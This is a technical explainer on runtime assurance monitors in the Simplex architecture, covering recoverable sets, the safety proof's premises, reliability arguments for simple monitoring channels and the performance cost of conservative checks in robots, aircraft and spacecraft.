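# Runtime Assurance Monitors: Simplicity, Determinism, Time Bounds and Isolation from Untrusted Controllers

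## What a runtime assurance monitor is and what its guarantee assumes

A runtime assurance monitor is a component that supervises a controller while it operates and hands control to a simpler, trusted controller before the system can become unsafe. Engineers use one when the main controller performs well but nobody can verify it to the level its hazards demand. For example, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) puts the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure in commercial aviation at one in a billion flight hours, far beyond what test flying can show. The supervised controller may be a neural network or a commercial autopilot sold without its source code. It may also be a person, as on the F-16, where an automatic system takes over from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground.

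### The parts and one control cycle

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe a draft aviation standard that divides the architecture into five parts. Names vary a good deal between research groups.

| Part | Trusted? | Job in each cycle | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted controller | No | Proposes a command that serves the mission | Primary, advanced or complex controller; complex function |
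| Input manager | Yes | Checks and conditions incoming data | Input assurance |
| Monitor | Yes | Decides whether the untrusted controller may keep control | Safety monitor, boundary monitor, decision module |
| Recovery controller | Yes | Produces a command that keeps the system safe | Backup, baseline or safety controller; recovery function |
| Switch | Yes | Passes exactly one source of commands to the actuators | Decision logic |

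Control software works in cycles of fixed length, such as a tenth of a second. At the start of each cycle, the input manager checks that the sensor readings are valid and consistent. The trusted side uses the data that pass to estimate the system's state, which includes where it is, how fast it is moving and what lies around it. The untrusted controller may read any data, including unverified data, and it proposes a command. The recovery controller computes the command it would give in the same situation. The monitor then checks whether the system could still be recovered after one more cycle under the untrusted controller. If it could, the switch sends the proposed command to the actuators. Otherwise, it sends the recovery command.

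Nagarajan and colleagues allow either a monitor that observes only the behaviour of the whole system or one that also inspects the untrusted controller's output. If the monitor does not receive the proposed command, its design has to allow for the worst command the untrusted controller could issue.

Designs also differ in when they return control to the untrusted controller. Hobbs and colleagues call a design unlatched if it does so as soon as the check passes again, and latched if the recovery controller keeps control until a separate release condition holds. Other designs do not switch between controllers, but solve a small optimisation problem in each cycle to find the safe command closest to the one proposed.

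### Safe states, recoverable states and the trigger threshold

For example, a vehicle might be moving at 10 m/s straight towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes are guaranteed to decelerate it at 5 m/s², and its untrusted controller can accelerate it at up to 3 m/s².

A state is safe if it violates no safety condition at that moment, which here means only that the vehicle has not hit the obstacle. This is a poor check for a monitor because a collision can already be unavoidable in a safe state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no controller can stop in time.

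What the monitor needs is the recoverable set. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, define it as the safe states from which, if the recovery controller takes over, every later state is safe too. For the vehicle, the set has an exact formula. Braking at b from speed v takes v/b seconds and covers v²/(2b) metres, so a state with distance d to the obstacle is recoverable when

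d ≥ v²/(2b).

At 10 m/s and 5 m/s² the vehicle needs 100/10 = 10 m to stop. Under full braking, the distance left and the distance needed shrink at the same rate, so a vehicle that starts inside the set stays inside it. Control theorists call this forward invariance, and the whole guarantee depends on it.

The recoverable set depends on the recovery controller. A controller that could also swerve might save the vehicle from a shorter distance. Hobbs and colleagues use the term viability kernel for the largest set that any controller within the actuators' limits could keep safe. For most real systems, engineers settle for a smaller set that they can compute, and they have two ways of doing so.

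Designers can describe the set in advance by a formula. If the dynamics are roughly linear and the recovery controller applies a command u = Kx to the state x, Abdi and colleagues obtain an ellipsoid, the states with xᵀPx < 1, by solving a convex optimisation problem for K and the matrix P. The monitor then only has to check that inequality. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the recovery manoeuvre from the current state and accept the state if the simulated path stays safe for a fixed time and ends somewhere known to be safe indefinitely, such as standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a simulation that tests only sampled points does not strictly prove that the path is safe between them. They also describe a variant in which the recovery manoeuvre may come from an unverified program. The monitor checks each proposed manoeuvre, and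 if no new one passes, the system follows the last one that passed.

A monitor that acted exactly at the edge of the recoverable set would work only if there were no delay or error. The trigger threshold, the limit at which the monitor acts, therefore lies inside that edge. Nagarajan and colleagues leave the size of this margin to the designer, who has to weigh timing, latency and what the recovery controller can do. The 10 m figure for the vehicle applies only when there is no delay.

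### The guarantee as an induction

To state the safety argument, let R be the recoverable set, and let F(x, u) be the state reached from state x after one cycle under command u.

1. The system starts in R.
2. Suppose it is in R at cycle k, in state xₖ, and the untrusted controller proposes u. The monitor computes F(xₖ, u).
3. If that state lies in R, the switch passes u, and the system is in R at cycle k + 1.
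4. If it does not, the switch passes the recovery command. The recovery controller never leaves R from inside it, so the system is again in R at cycle k + 1.

By induction, the system is in R at every cycle, and every state in R is safe. Hobbs and colleagues give this argument for their simplest algorithm. Abdi and colleagues describe a stricter check, which covers every state the system could reach during the interval, not only the state at the end.

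These steps don't depend on how the untrusted controller produced u, so the guarantee holds for any untrusted controller. Hobbs and colleagues consider it a main advantage that engineers can change the controller without repeating the safety proof. The guarantee covers only safety, so a vehicle that stops as soon as it can and never moves again still satisfies it.

### What the proof takes for granted

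The premise of step 1 is explicit. If somebody engages the untrusted controller at 10 m/s with 8 m to go, the proof does not apply. Nagarajan and colleagues turn this into a design rule. Every operating point of the untrusted controller must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery controller that can deal with it, and the designer must forbid operation anywhere else. The remaining steps depend on five further premises that are not visible in the notation.

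First, the check has to be correct. Besides bug-free code, this requires that the set R be invariant under the recovery controller and that F describe the real vehicle. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver 4 m/s² where the designers assumed 5. The vehicle now needs 12.5 m to stop, so if the monitor triggers at 10 m, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues state that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid once reality deviates significantly from the model. The usual remedy is to model a range of possible behaviours and require invariance under all of them. Someone then has to verify the set, the model and the code, which is why the monitor should be simple.

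The proof also assumes determinism, meaning that there is one definite answer to whether a given state is in R. It therefore doesn't cover a monitor that accepts a state on one run and rejects the same state on the next, or a pair of monitors that disagree with no rule for settling it. Nagarajan and colleagues accordingly require a design with several monitors to give the switch a single, unambiguous selection.

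The sensors, monitor, switch and brakes all take time to act, which steps 2 to 4 leave out, and the vehicle keeps moving towards the obstacle in the meantime. A verdict that was correct for the vehicle's earlier position may be wrong for its current one. The argument therefore requires an upper limit on the total delay rather than a typical value.

The monitor must also run, unaltered, in every cycle. Abdi and colleagues criticise the original architecture because it protects the plant only from faults in the untrusted controller. If a fault in the shared operating system crashes the monitor or the recovery controller, the guarantee is lost. In their own design, the recovery controller writes its command to the actuators first, and the monitor then decides whether to permit a replacement. If the monitor fails to run, the safe command stays in place. Even so, they must assume that faults can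 stop the trusted parts from running but cannot change their logic or output. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, NASA's preliminary recommendations on the subject, Brat and Pai (2023) add that the monitor must survive whatever conditions cause the supervised system to fail. An event that disables both at once is a common-cause failure, and the defences against it are generally called isolation.

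Finally, the proof applies to the true state xₖ, but the monitor has only an estimate of it. If the range sensor reports 12 m when the obstacle is 9 m away, even a perfect monitor can calculate from that reading that there is room to stop, and the vehicle will crash. Improving the monitor's code cannot fix this. Abdi and colleagues assume that faults do not alter sensor readings. This matters because a bad estimate can corrupt the recovery as well as the decision to start it. Hobbs and colleagues note that a failed navigation unit could cause the F-16's system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

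### Where the idea came from

A similar structure appeared in computer security in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. Users could write and run their own programs, and Anderson's panel assumed that a user might be hostile. The panel favoured a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

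Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, sets three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamperproof, because otherwise its verdicts are worthless. It must always be invoked, because any program that bypasses the check becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny. And it must be small enough that its analysis and testing can be shown to be complete, because otherwise there is no basis for certifying the system. Anderson equates being small enough with being capable of proof.

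GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time, met none of the requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The whole operating system could not serve as the mechanism either, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

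Anderson's requirements correspond closely to the premises about correctness and isolation. The timing premise has no real counterpart, because a program can usually wait for permission to open a file, whereas a vehicle cannot wait. The reference monitor also doesn't have to estimate a physical state. It does need the user's identity, but Anderson left identifying users and working hardware outside the concept.

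Runtime assurance descends from the problem of how to upgrade a factory without stopping it. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted a proven process improvement because the last attempt to modify the control code had brought production down. Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote does not solve this problem, because upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect, and upgrading the majority makes the system fail if the new version has a bug.

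Their architecture, Simplex, relied instead on what they called analytic redundancy: two controllers that may give different outputs so long as both meet the same requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both give passengers enough oxygen. The new controller, which performed better, could then run while the old one stood by. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the scheme to a vapour deposition process used in making semiconductors. Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* described it in more general terms. Crenshaw's *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008) summarises Sha's version as switching between a high-assurance subsystem and a high-performance one. Nagarajan and colleagues trace how the idea later entered aviation, through a 2013 study at the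 US Air Force Research Laboratory that used the name run time assurance, to a first industry standard in 2017.

Learned controllers fitted the scheme without any change to the proof, because the proof does not depend on the untrusted controller's internals. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, now define that controller as one that may contain deep neural networks. Brat and Pai insist that developers must still assure the controller a monitor supervises, and Hobbs and colleagues likewise do not regard a monitor as a substitute for some confidence in that controller.

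Maderbacher and colleagues are concerned instead with the trusted side. They observe that the original Simplex papers and many recent ones assume a verified recovery controller and a correct switching rule, and they call these assumptions very strong. Justifying them requires a proof that the recovery controller stays safe for unlimited time. The standard verification tools use approximations whose errors accumulate, so for some systems they fail to complete the proof.

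## Why the monitor must be simpler than what it watches

A monitor is also a program and can have bugs. It is still useful if it catches most of the untrusted controller's failures. An assessor therefore needs to know how often both fail at once, and the obvious way to calculate this gives the wrong answer.

Suppose a safety system has two channels, either of which can bring the plant to a safe state. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, and engineers rate each channel by its probability of failure on demand. If each channel fails on one demand in 1,000, both fail together on one in a million only if their failures are independent. They usually aren't, because some demands are harder to handle than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of these and never on the rest. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. But even if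 the channels fail independently on the hard demands, both fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands. That is one in 10,000, a hundred times the rate found by multiplying their overall failure rates.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the probability that both channels fail as the product of their individual failure probabilities plus a covariance, which measures how far the same demands are difficult for both channels. In the example, the covariance is about 10⁻⁴, much larger than the product. Engineers seldom know the covariance for real software and cannot easily estimate it.

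### The multi-version experiments

In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The program evaluates fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, and produces 241 results. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

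Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times, or on under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

In a preliminary analysis, every common fault turned up at both universities, so a shared teacher does not explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson concluded that the reliability of a multi-version system may be lower than the independence assumption predicts.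 They did not conclude that multiple versions never help, and they warned that their result came from a single application.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. If these programs had failed independently, 115 coincident failures would have been expected, but there were 429. Many of the faulty versions computed the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Using different programming languages did not eliminate shared failures. Among the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

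Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three versions and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, though the worst groups still failed 419 times. A monitor that amounts to a second full version of the controller would probably help too, but nobody could say in advance by how much.

### Sizewell B and the possibly perfect channel

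A way round the problem came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station whose protection system had been difficult to assess in the early 1990s. The station has a primary and a secondary protection system, and either can shut the reactor down. The primary one runs about 100,000 lines of code, because it also tests its own hardware and manages its redundant parts to stay available. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was correct, so the requirement was only that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000.

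The secondary system is hardwired, does much less than the primary, and does not depend on software. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that its simplicity might have supported a claim that it had no design faults. A regulator would hardly accept that claim as certain, but might accept it as probable. Assessors would then have two different kinds of number to combine: how often the complex channel fails, and how likely it is that the simple channel has any fault that matters.

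Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. B is perfect if it will never fail in a critical way, however long it runs. Let pB be the probability that B is not perfect. The following argument assumes that pA and pB are known.

1. Every demand falls into one of four cases, depending on whether A fails on it and whether B is perfect.
2. If A succeeds, the system is safe, which disposes of two cases. If A fails and B is perfect, B succeeds, which disposes of a third. So P(system fails) = P(system fails, given that A fails and B is imperfect) × P(A fails and B is imperfect).
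3. Nobody knows the first factor, so assume the worst and set it to 1. An imperfect B then fails whenever A does, and P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
4. Knowing that B is imperfect tells us nothing about whether A fails on this particular demand. The probability of both is therefore the product, and P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

With pA = 0.001 and pB = 0.01, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. If channel B were instead known to fail on 1% of demands, those demands could include every one on which A fails, and the pair would then be no better than A alone.

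The two kinds of B differ at step 4. If B merely fails now and then, A's failure suggests that the demand is hard, which makes B more likely to fail too. But B is imperfect if it contains a fault that some demand would trigger, and whether it does was settled when its developers finished it. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, illustrate this with two urns of white and black balls. One urn holds all possible demands, with a black ball for each demand on which A fails. The other holds all the programs that B's development process might have produced, with a black ball for each imperfect one, and the draw from one urn does not affect the draw from the other.

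In runtime assurance, A is the untrusted controller. B has to include the monitor, the switch and the recovery controller, because all three are needed to reach safety. If we know nothing about the untrusted controller, pA could be as high as 1, and the bound is then pB, or one in 100 here. This is a good reason to insist, as Brat and Pai do, that developers still assure the controller that a monitor supervises.

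### When nobody knows pA and pB

In practice, assessors have only beliefs about pA and pB, and these beliefs may be linked. If A fails in testing, assessors may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so trust B less too. The average of pA × pB is then larger than the product of the two averages.

Littlewood and Rushby propose to gather all such shared doubts into one number, C, and to assume that if there is a common fault, both channels are certain to fail. Writing PA and PB for the assessors' estimates when there is no common fault, this gives

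P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB.

For C they suggest 10⁻⁵, a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause failure. With the earlier figures, the total is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it from C. If both estimates improve to 10⁻⁴, their product drops to 10⁻⁸, but the total stays just above 10⁻⁵. Making the monitor simpler therefore helps little once shared causes account for most of the total.

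Another approach assumes nothing about how the beliefs are linked. Littlewood and Rushby quote its rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% sure that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that pB is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

The rule does not cover the other 15%, which can matter a great deal. Zhao and colleagues consider an assessor who is 95% sure that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% sure that pB is below 10⁻². The best guaranteed upper limit on the average failure probability is about 0.05, because in the remaining 5% of cases both numbers might be 1. If the assessor is also certain that pA is no worse than 10⁻³ and pB no worse than 0.1, the limit falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The result therefore depends mostly on being able to bound how high pA and pB could be if the main estimates are wrong.

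### False alarms and monitored controllers

With two channels, either one can also shut the plant down when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby treat these false alarms separately, because a missed hazard needs a demand and a false alarm can happen at any time. If demands arrive at rate d, then

missed-hazard rate ≤ d × (C + PA × PB),

false-alarm rate ≤ FA2 + FB2 × PB2.

Here FA2 is A's false-alarm rate, PB2 is the probability that B has any fault that could cause a false alarm, and FB2 is how often B would raise false alarms if it had such a fault. Rare demands reduce the rate of missed hazards but not the rate of false alarms.

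A controller under a runtime monitor works all the time, so it has a failure rate, FA, rather than a probability of failure on demand. Only the monitor can raise an alarm. The formulas become

missed-hazard rate ≤ M1 + FA × PB1,

false-alarm rate ≤ M2 + FB2 × PB2,

where PB1 is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a hazard. M1 and M2 cover failures of anything the controller and monitor share, such as sensors and the software that processes their readings, which was at fault in the upset of an Airbus A330 in 2008. To get the total risk per unit of time, multiply the missed-hazard rate by the cost of a missed hazard and the false-alarm rate by the cost of a false alarm, and add the two.

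Suppose the controller fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours and PB1 is 10⁻³. The missed-hazard rate is then 10⁻⁸ per hour plus M1, a large improvement that requires only a modest claim about the monitor. False alarms are harder to deal with because the controller's low failure rate does not multiply the monitor's. If a false alarm has serious consequences, Littlewood and Rushby think that PB2 may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. If failure-free testing brought FB2 down to around 10⁻³, PB2 would only need to be around 10⁻³ as well.

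### Perfect at the wrong task

For two-channel systems, Littlewood and Rushby count a wrong specification as an imperfection, so a proof that the code meets its specification is only evidence of perfection. They use a narrower definition for monitors, under which a monitor is perfect if it always detects the property its designers chose, even if that property is a poor sign of danger.

American Airlines Flight 903 shows the difference. In May 1997, a monitor on this Airbus A300 treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign of a faulty data bus. The aircraft had stalled and was actually rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset of the bus, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor had met its specification. How well a monitored property matches the real danger varies from one situation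 to the next, so that match needs its own reliability figure. If that figure is poor, a tiny pB gives little assurance.

The tanks feeding an Airbus A340's engines nearly emptied on a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005, and two engines stopped, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the pumps was issuing correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to prevent false alarms. They would have monitored how the fuel was distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier. They advise designers to take the monitored property from the safety case, the documented argument that the whole system is safe, because critical software usually meets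 its own detailed requirements and the faults often lie in those requirements. Tools can then generate the monitor's code from a formal statement of the property.

### Where evidence for a small pB could come from

There is only one B, so nobody can measure pB by counting. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for thoroughly verified software, but they concede that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. They also say that if the final assessment finds even one fault, the claim of perfection is void and the developers must replace the whole channel.

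Rushby, in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, gives two readings of the record of aircraft software and does not know which is right. If certified flight software fails less than once in a billion hours, the usual verification may achieve a probability of imperfection below 10⁻⁹. But several incidents suggest that the true failure rate may be nearer 10⁻⁷ per hour, in which case testing might account for a factor of 10⁻³ and verification for only 10⁻⁴.

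Ordinary programming does not come close to either. In the 1986 experiment, 21 of the 27 versions failed at least once, although the programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long and had all passed their acceptance tests. pB for such a program is therefore at least about 0.78, since the other six may have faults that never showed. For the AI-written versions, 21 out of 48 gives at least 0.44. With pA = 0.001 and pB = 0.78, the bound is 0.00078, barely better than the 0.001 for A alone.

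Running more tests helps surprisingly little. Zhao and colleagues point out that a program may run for a long time without failing either because it is perfect or because it has a fault that almost never shows. In their example, which used starting values loosely based on the 1986 data, the upper bound on pB was 0.765 after 1,000 failure-free demands, 0.760 after 100,000 and still 0.760 after ten million.

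Their answer is to ask for less than perfection. They call a channel quasi-perfect if its probability of failure on demand is below some very small number ε. For instance, a reactor protection channel that faces two demands a year for 50 years has a 99% chance of never failing if ε is about 10⁻⁴. With pB now standing for the probability that B is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB.

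The first term is needed because a quasi-perfect B can still fail, in the worst case exactly when A does. With pA = 0.001, pB = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, only slightly above the 10⁻⁵ from pA × pB alone. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the bound is ten times higher, so a value of ε that looks adequate for one reactor's lifetime would be too large to support this claim.

In return, testing can now lower the bound on pB. In the same example with ε = 10⁻⁶, ten million failure-free demands bring the bound down to 0.00014, but a hundred thousand leave it at 0.74. The benefit appears only once the number of tests is well above 1/ε. By that point, ordinary statistics would already support a claim that B fails less than once in a million demands, without the idea of perfection. Because testing alone takes so many demands to establish a small pB, most of the evidence has to come from analysing the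 program itself, which is practical only if the program is simple.

A reviewer of the 2017 paper objected that assessors who will not commit to a full probability distribution may be just as reluctant to commit to a few points on it, since the legal consequences of being wrong are the same. Zhao and colleagues accept that the task remains difficult, but reply that an assessor who cannot supply even these few numbers cannot make a trustworthy claim by this method and should not make one.

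### Sha's model of complexity and effort

The bound rewards a small pB but does not say why a simple program should have one. Sha (2001), in *Using simplicity to control complexity*, approached the question through the development budget. The argument also appears in the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's own. It starts from three postulates: complex software is harder to make reliable, the last few bugs are the hardest to remove, and every project has a limited budget. A reliability function that fits the first two is

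R = e^(−kCt/E),

where R is the probability of running for time t without failure, C is the complexity of the software, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. The limited budget means that a team writing three versions can spend only a third of the effort on each.

The slides use a program that fails on average once every ten years when its complexity and the total effort are both 1. The formula gives the following figures for one year of operation, with the same total effort in each design.

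| Design | Reliability after one year |
|---|---|
| One complex program | 0.905 |
| Three complex programs with a majority vote | 0.833 |
| One complex program and a backup with C = 0.1, sharing the effort equally | 0.996 |

The last figure comes from multiplying two failure probabilities, which assumes that the programs fail independently, and the multi-version experiments discredit that assumption. But even if the complex program fails every time the backup does, the pair is as reliable as the backup alone, at 0.980, which is still better than the single program.

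Other assumptions are harder to remove. Many other formulas would also fit the postulates, and the slides contain no data showing that failure rates rise in proportion to complexity or fall in proportion to effort. They also don't define a unit for complexity. The calculation ignores the complexity that the monitor and switch add and the possibility that either could fail.

Finally, a backup with a tenth of the complexity has to exist. One example in the slides is power steering, where a mechanical linkage keeps the car steerable if the power fails, though the driver has to work harder. Another is a programmer who is certain to get a slow sorting routine right but has only an even chance with a fast one. The programmer can use the fast routine, check its output and fall back on the slow one if the check fails. Checking is easier than sorting, but the check has to be complete. A check that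 tested only whether the items were in order would accept an empty list as output.

### What counts as simple

Brat and Pai call a runtime assurance scheme simple if it is less complex than the system it observes and "simpler to specify and validate." For complexity, they refer to a framework in which a simple domain is stable and linear, with well-understood causes and effects. This standard is comparative, so it is easy to meet when the observed system is a large neural network. A monitor of 50,000 lines might qualify even though nobody could fully analyse it. They set an absolute limit separately, by requiring that the monitor be verifiable with high assurance.

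The kind of complexity a design reduces also matters. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, distinguish the complexity of the problem, of the program and of the computation. A monitor that simulates a recovery manoeuvre may be a short program that needs a lot of computation. One that looks up the answer in a table computes almost nothing, but somebody has to verify every entry. Neither can be simpler than the problem it solves, so the largest reductions in complexity come from giving the monitor a simpler problem, such as stopping before an obstacle rather than driving well. Elks (2024), in *Complexity Awareness as a First Class Citizen*, separates how hard a system is for a person to understand from the number and variety of its components and interfaces, which designers can count and limit.

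Lines of code are easiest to count, but the 1986 programs show that a low count guarantees little. The amount of memory the monitor carries from one cycle to the next is often more informative, because each extra bit doubles the number of internal states a reviewer has to consider. An unlatched check may need no memory, whereas a latched one has to remember at least whether it has triggered. Adding modes also multiplies the possible changes between them, from six with three modes to ninety with ten.

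The most demanding test is whether anyone can check every case, as Anderson required of the reference monitor in 1972. The braking check from the vehicle example, d ≥ v²/(2b), has a fixed b, no memory and 16-bit readings for distance and speed, so there are about 4.3 billion possible inputs. A computer that tries a million per second can test them all in just over an hour. If the monitor also takes a 16-bit reading of how slippery the road is, testing every input takes about nine years, and the practical way to cover every case is a mathematical proof.

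## What a simple check can cover and what it costs in performance

The braking check is simple enough to prove correct, but it treats every obstacle as stationary and straight ahead, and its only response is to stop. It will stop the vehicle behind a parked van even when the untrusted controller was about to steer safely round it. Designers can make the monitor more elaborate so that it blocks fewer safe actions, but they then have more to verify. The table lists five decision rules, from simplest to most complex. All five also depend on a reliable switch and state estimate.

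| Decision rule | What engineers must trust | Work in each cycle | Safe behaviour it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | The limit and the recovery controller | One comparison | A great deal, because the limit has to suit the worst case |
| Recoverable set computed in advance | The set, the model behind it and the recovery controller | One prediction step and a formula or table lookup | Any recoverable state that the computed set leaves out |
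| Simulated recovery | The model, the simulator and a small set of safe end states | One complete recovery manoeuvre | Manoeuvres that are safe but could not be broken off halfway |
| Control barrier function filter | The barrier function, the model and the solver | One small optimisation problem | Fast approaches to the edge of the recoverable set |
| Black-Box Simplex | The model, the check and the stored commands | One candidate sequence and its check | Commands for which the planner finds no safe continuation |

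### Fixed limits

A fixed limit compares one measured quantity with one number. If a vehicle needs 40 m to stop from its top speed of 20 m/s, a monitor that checks only distance must take over at 40 m, whatever the speed. At 5 m/s the vehicle needs only 2.5 m, so the monitor takes over far too early. This limit blocks all combinations of speed up to 20 m/s and distance up to 40 m, including the two thirds that are recoverable.

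It can also be hard to choose the limit. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) studied a neural network that uses camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway. The study ran the network in a flight simulator from many starting positions and counted a run as a failure if the aircraft strayed beyond a set distance from the centreline. Almost every run failed with a limit of 30 feet, about half failed with 40 feet, and none failed with 50 feet. A monitor set at 30 feet would therefore interrupt nearly every taxi, while a very wide limit might let the aircraft leave the runway before the monitor acted. At 40 feet, runs that began left of the centreline succeeded much more often than those that began on the right, and no single limit can account for that difference.

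A timer makes a limit more selective and adds little to the check. One rule proposed by He and colleagues raises an alarm only if the heading error exceeds 10 degrees for about ten seconds, because the steering controller corrects brief deviations itself.

### Recoverable sets computed in advance

The formula d ≥ v²/(2b) takes speed into account, so it avoids the unnecessary restrictions of a fixed limit. It is exact because the vehicle has only two state variables and one recovery manoeuvre. For more general systems, the survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes the set of safe states on a grid over the state space. The monitor can look up the result with little computation, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, the vehicle needs 10,000 grid points, while a spacecraft with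 three position and three velocity variables needs a trillion.

Engineers therefore often use a simpler shape that fits inside the true set. In one example from Hobbs and colleagues, the position and speed of a weight on a damped spring must stay within fixed bounds, so the permitted states form a square. The ellipse they prove safe fills about 69% of that square. Some of the permitted states outside the ellipse are unrecoverable, but the monitor also blocks the recoverable ones.

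Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) measured how much this can reduce performance in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*. Their wheeled delivery robot had to stay within 1 m of a planned path. The untrusted controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the recovery controller was a standard steering rule with a top speed of 0.5 m/s. To find the recoverable set, they simulated the recovery controller from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths. They then tested each controller 30 times in simulation on a square track.

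| Controller on the square track | Mean speed (m/s) | Largest deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 0.730 | 1.375 |
| Recovery controller alone | 0.490 | 0.539 |
| Learned controller with monitor | 0.492 | 0.708 |

The monitor kept the robot within its limit but removed almost all of the learned controller's speed advantage. On a gently curving track, however, it hardly intervened, and the mean speed was 0.543 m/s, compared with 0.544 m/s without it.

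Jäger and colleagues blame a conservative recoverable set and a long dwell time, the minimum time the recovery controller stays in control after taking over. They set the dwell time to 12.45 seconds, the longest the recovery controller had taken to settle on the path. At 0.5 m/s the robot covers about 6 m in that time, and the straight sides of the track were 7.5 or 10 m long. A single trigger at a corner could therefore keep the robot slow for most of the way to the next corner.

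The results also expose a weakness in the safety argument, which relies on a recoverable set estimated from sampled simulations rather than proven. The simulations predicted that the robot would never stray more than 0.681 m under the recovery controller. It strayed 0.708 m, and 0.936 m when an undertrained network was in charge, because the random paths in the simulations had not included such sharp corners. The robot still stayed within the 1 m limit, but only because the limit left enough margin.

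A later design by Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, addresses both causes. They divide the operating conditions into ranges and certify a separate recoverable set for each range, and the monitor then assembles the set that suits the current conditions. They also provide several recovery controllers so the monitor can choose one that recovers faster. The monitor's decision takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. Most of the extra work is therefore done before deployment, by the engineers who certify the sets.

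### Simulating the recovery in each cycle

A monitor that simulates the recovery manoeuvre needs only a small verified set in which the manoeuvre can end. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a larger verified set allows a shorter simulation. Shorter simulations are preferable because prediction errors grow with the length of the simulation.

A monitor can allow for such errors by simulating many possible futures together. *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) tests this on a laboratory platform that rotates like a spacecraft. A person steers the platform with a joystick, and it must keep pointing within a fixed angle of a given direction despite small unknown torques. In each cycle, the monitor computes a box that contains every state the platform could reach under the person's command. It then computes a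 series of boxes that contain the states the platform could reach from there under the recovery controller. The monitor accepts the command if every box respects the angle limit and the last one lies inside the verified set. This takes about 1 millisecond out of every 100. The boxes also contain some states that the platform cannot reach, so the monitor will sometimes reject a safe command.

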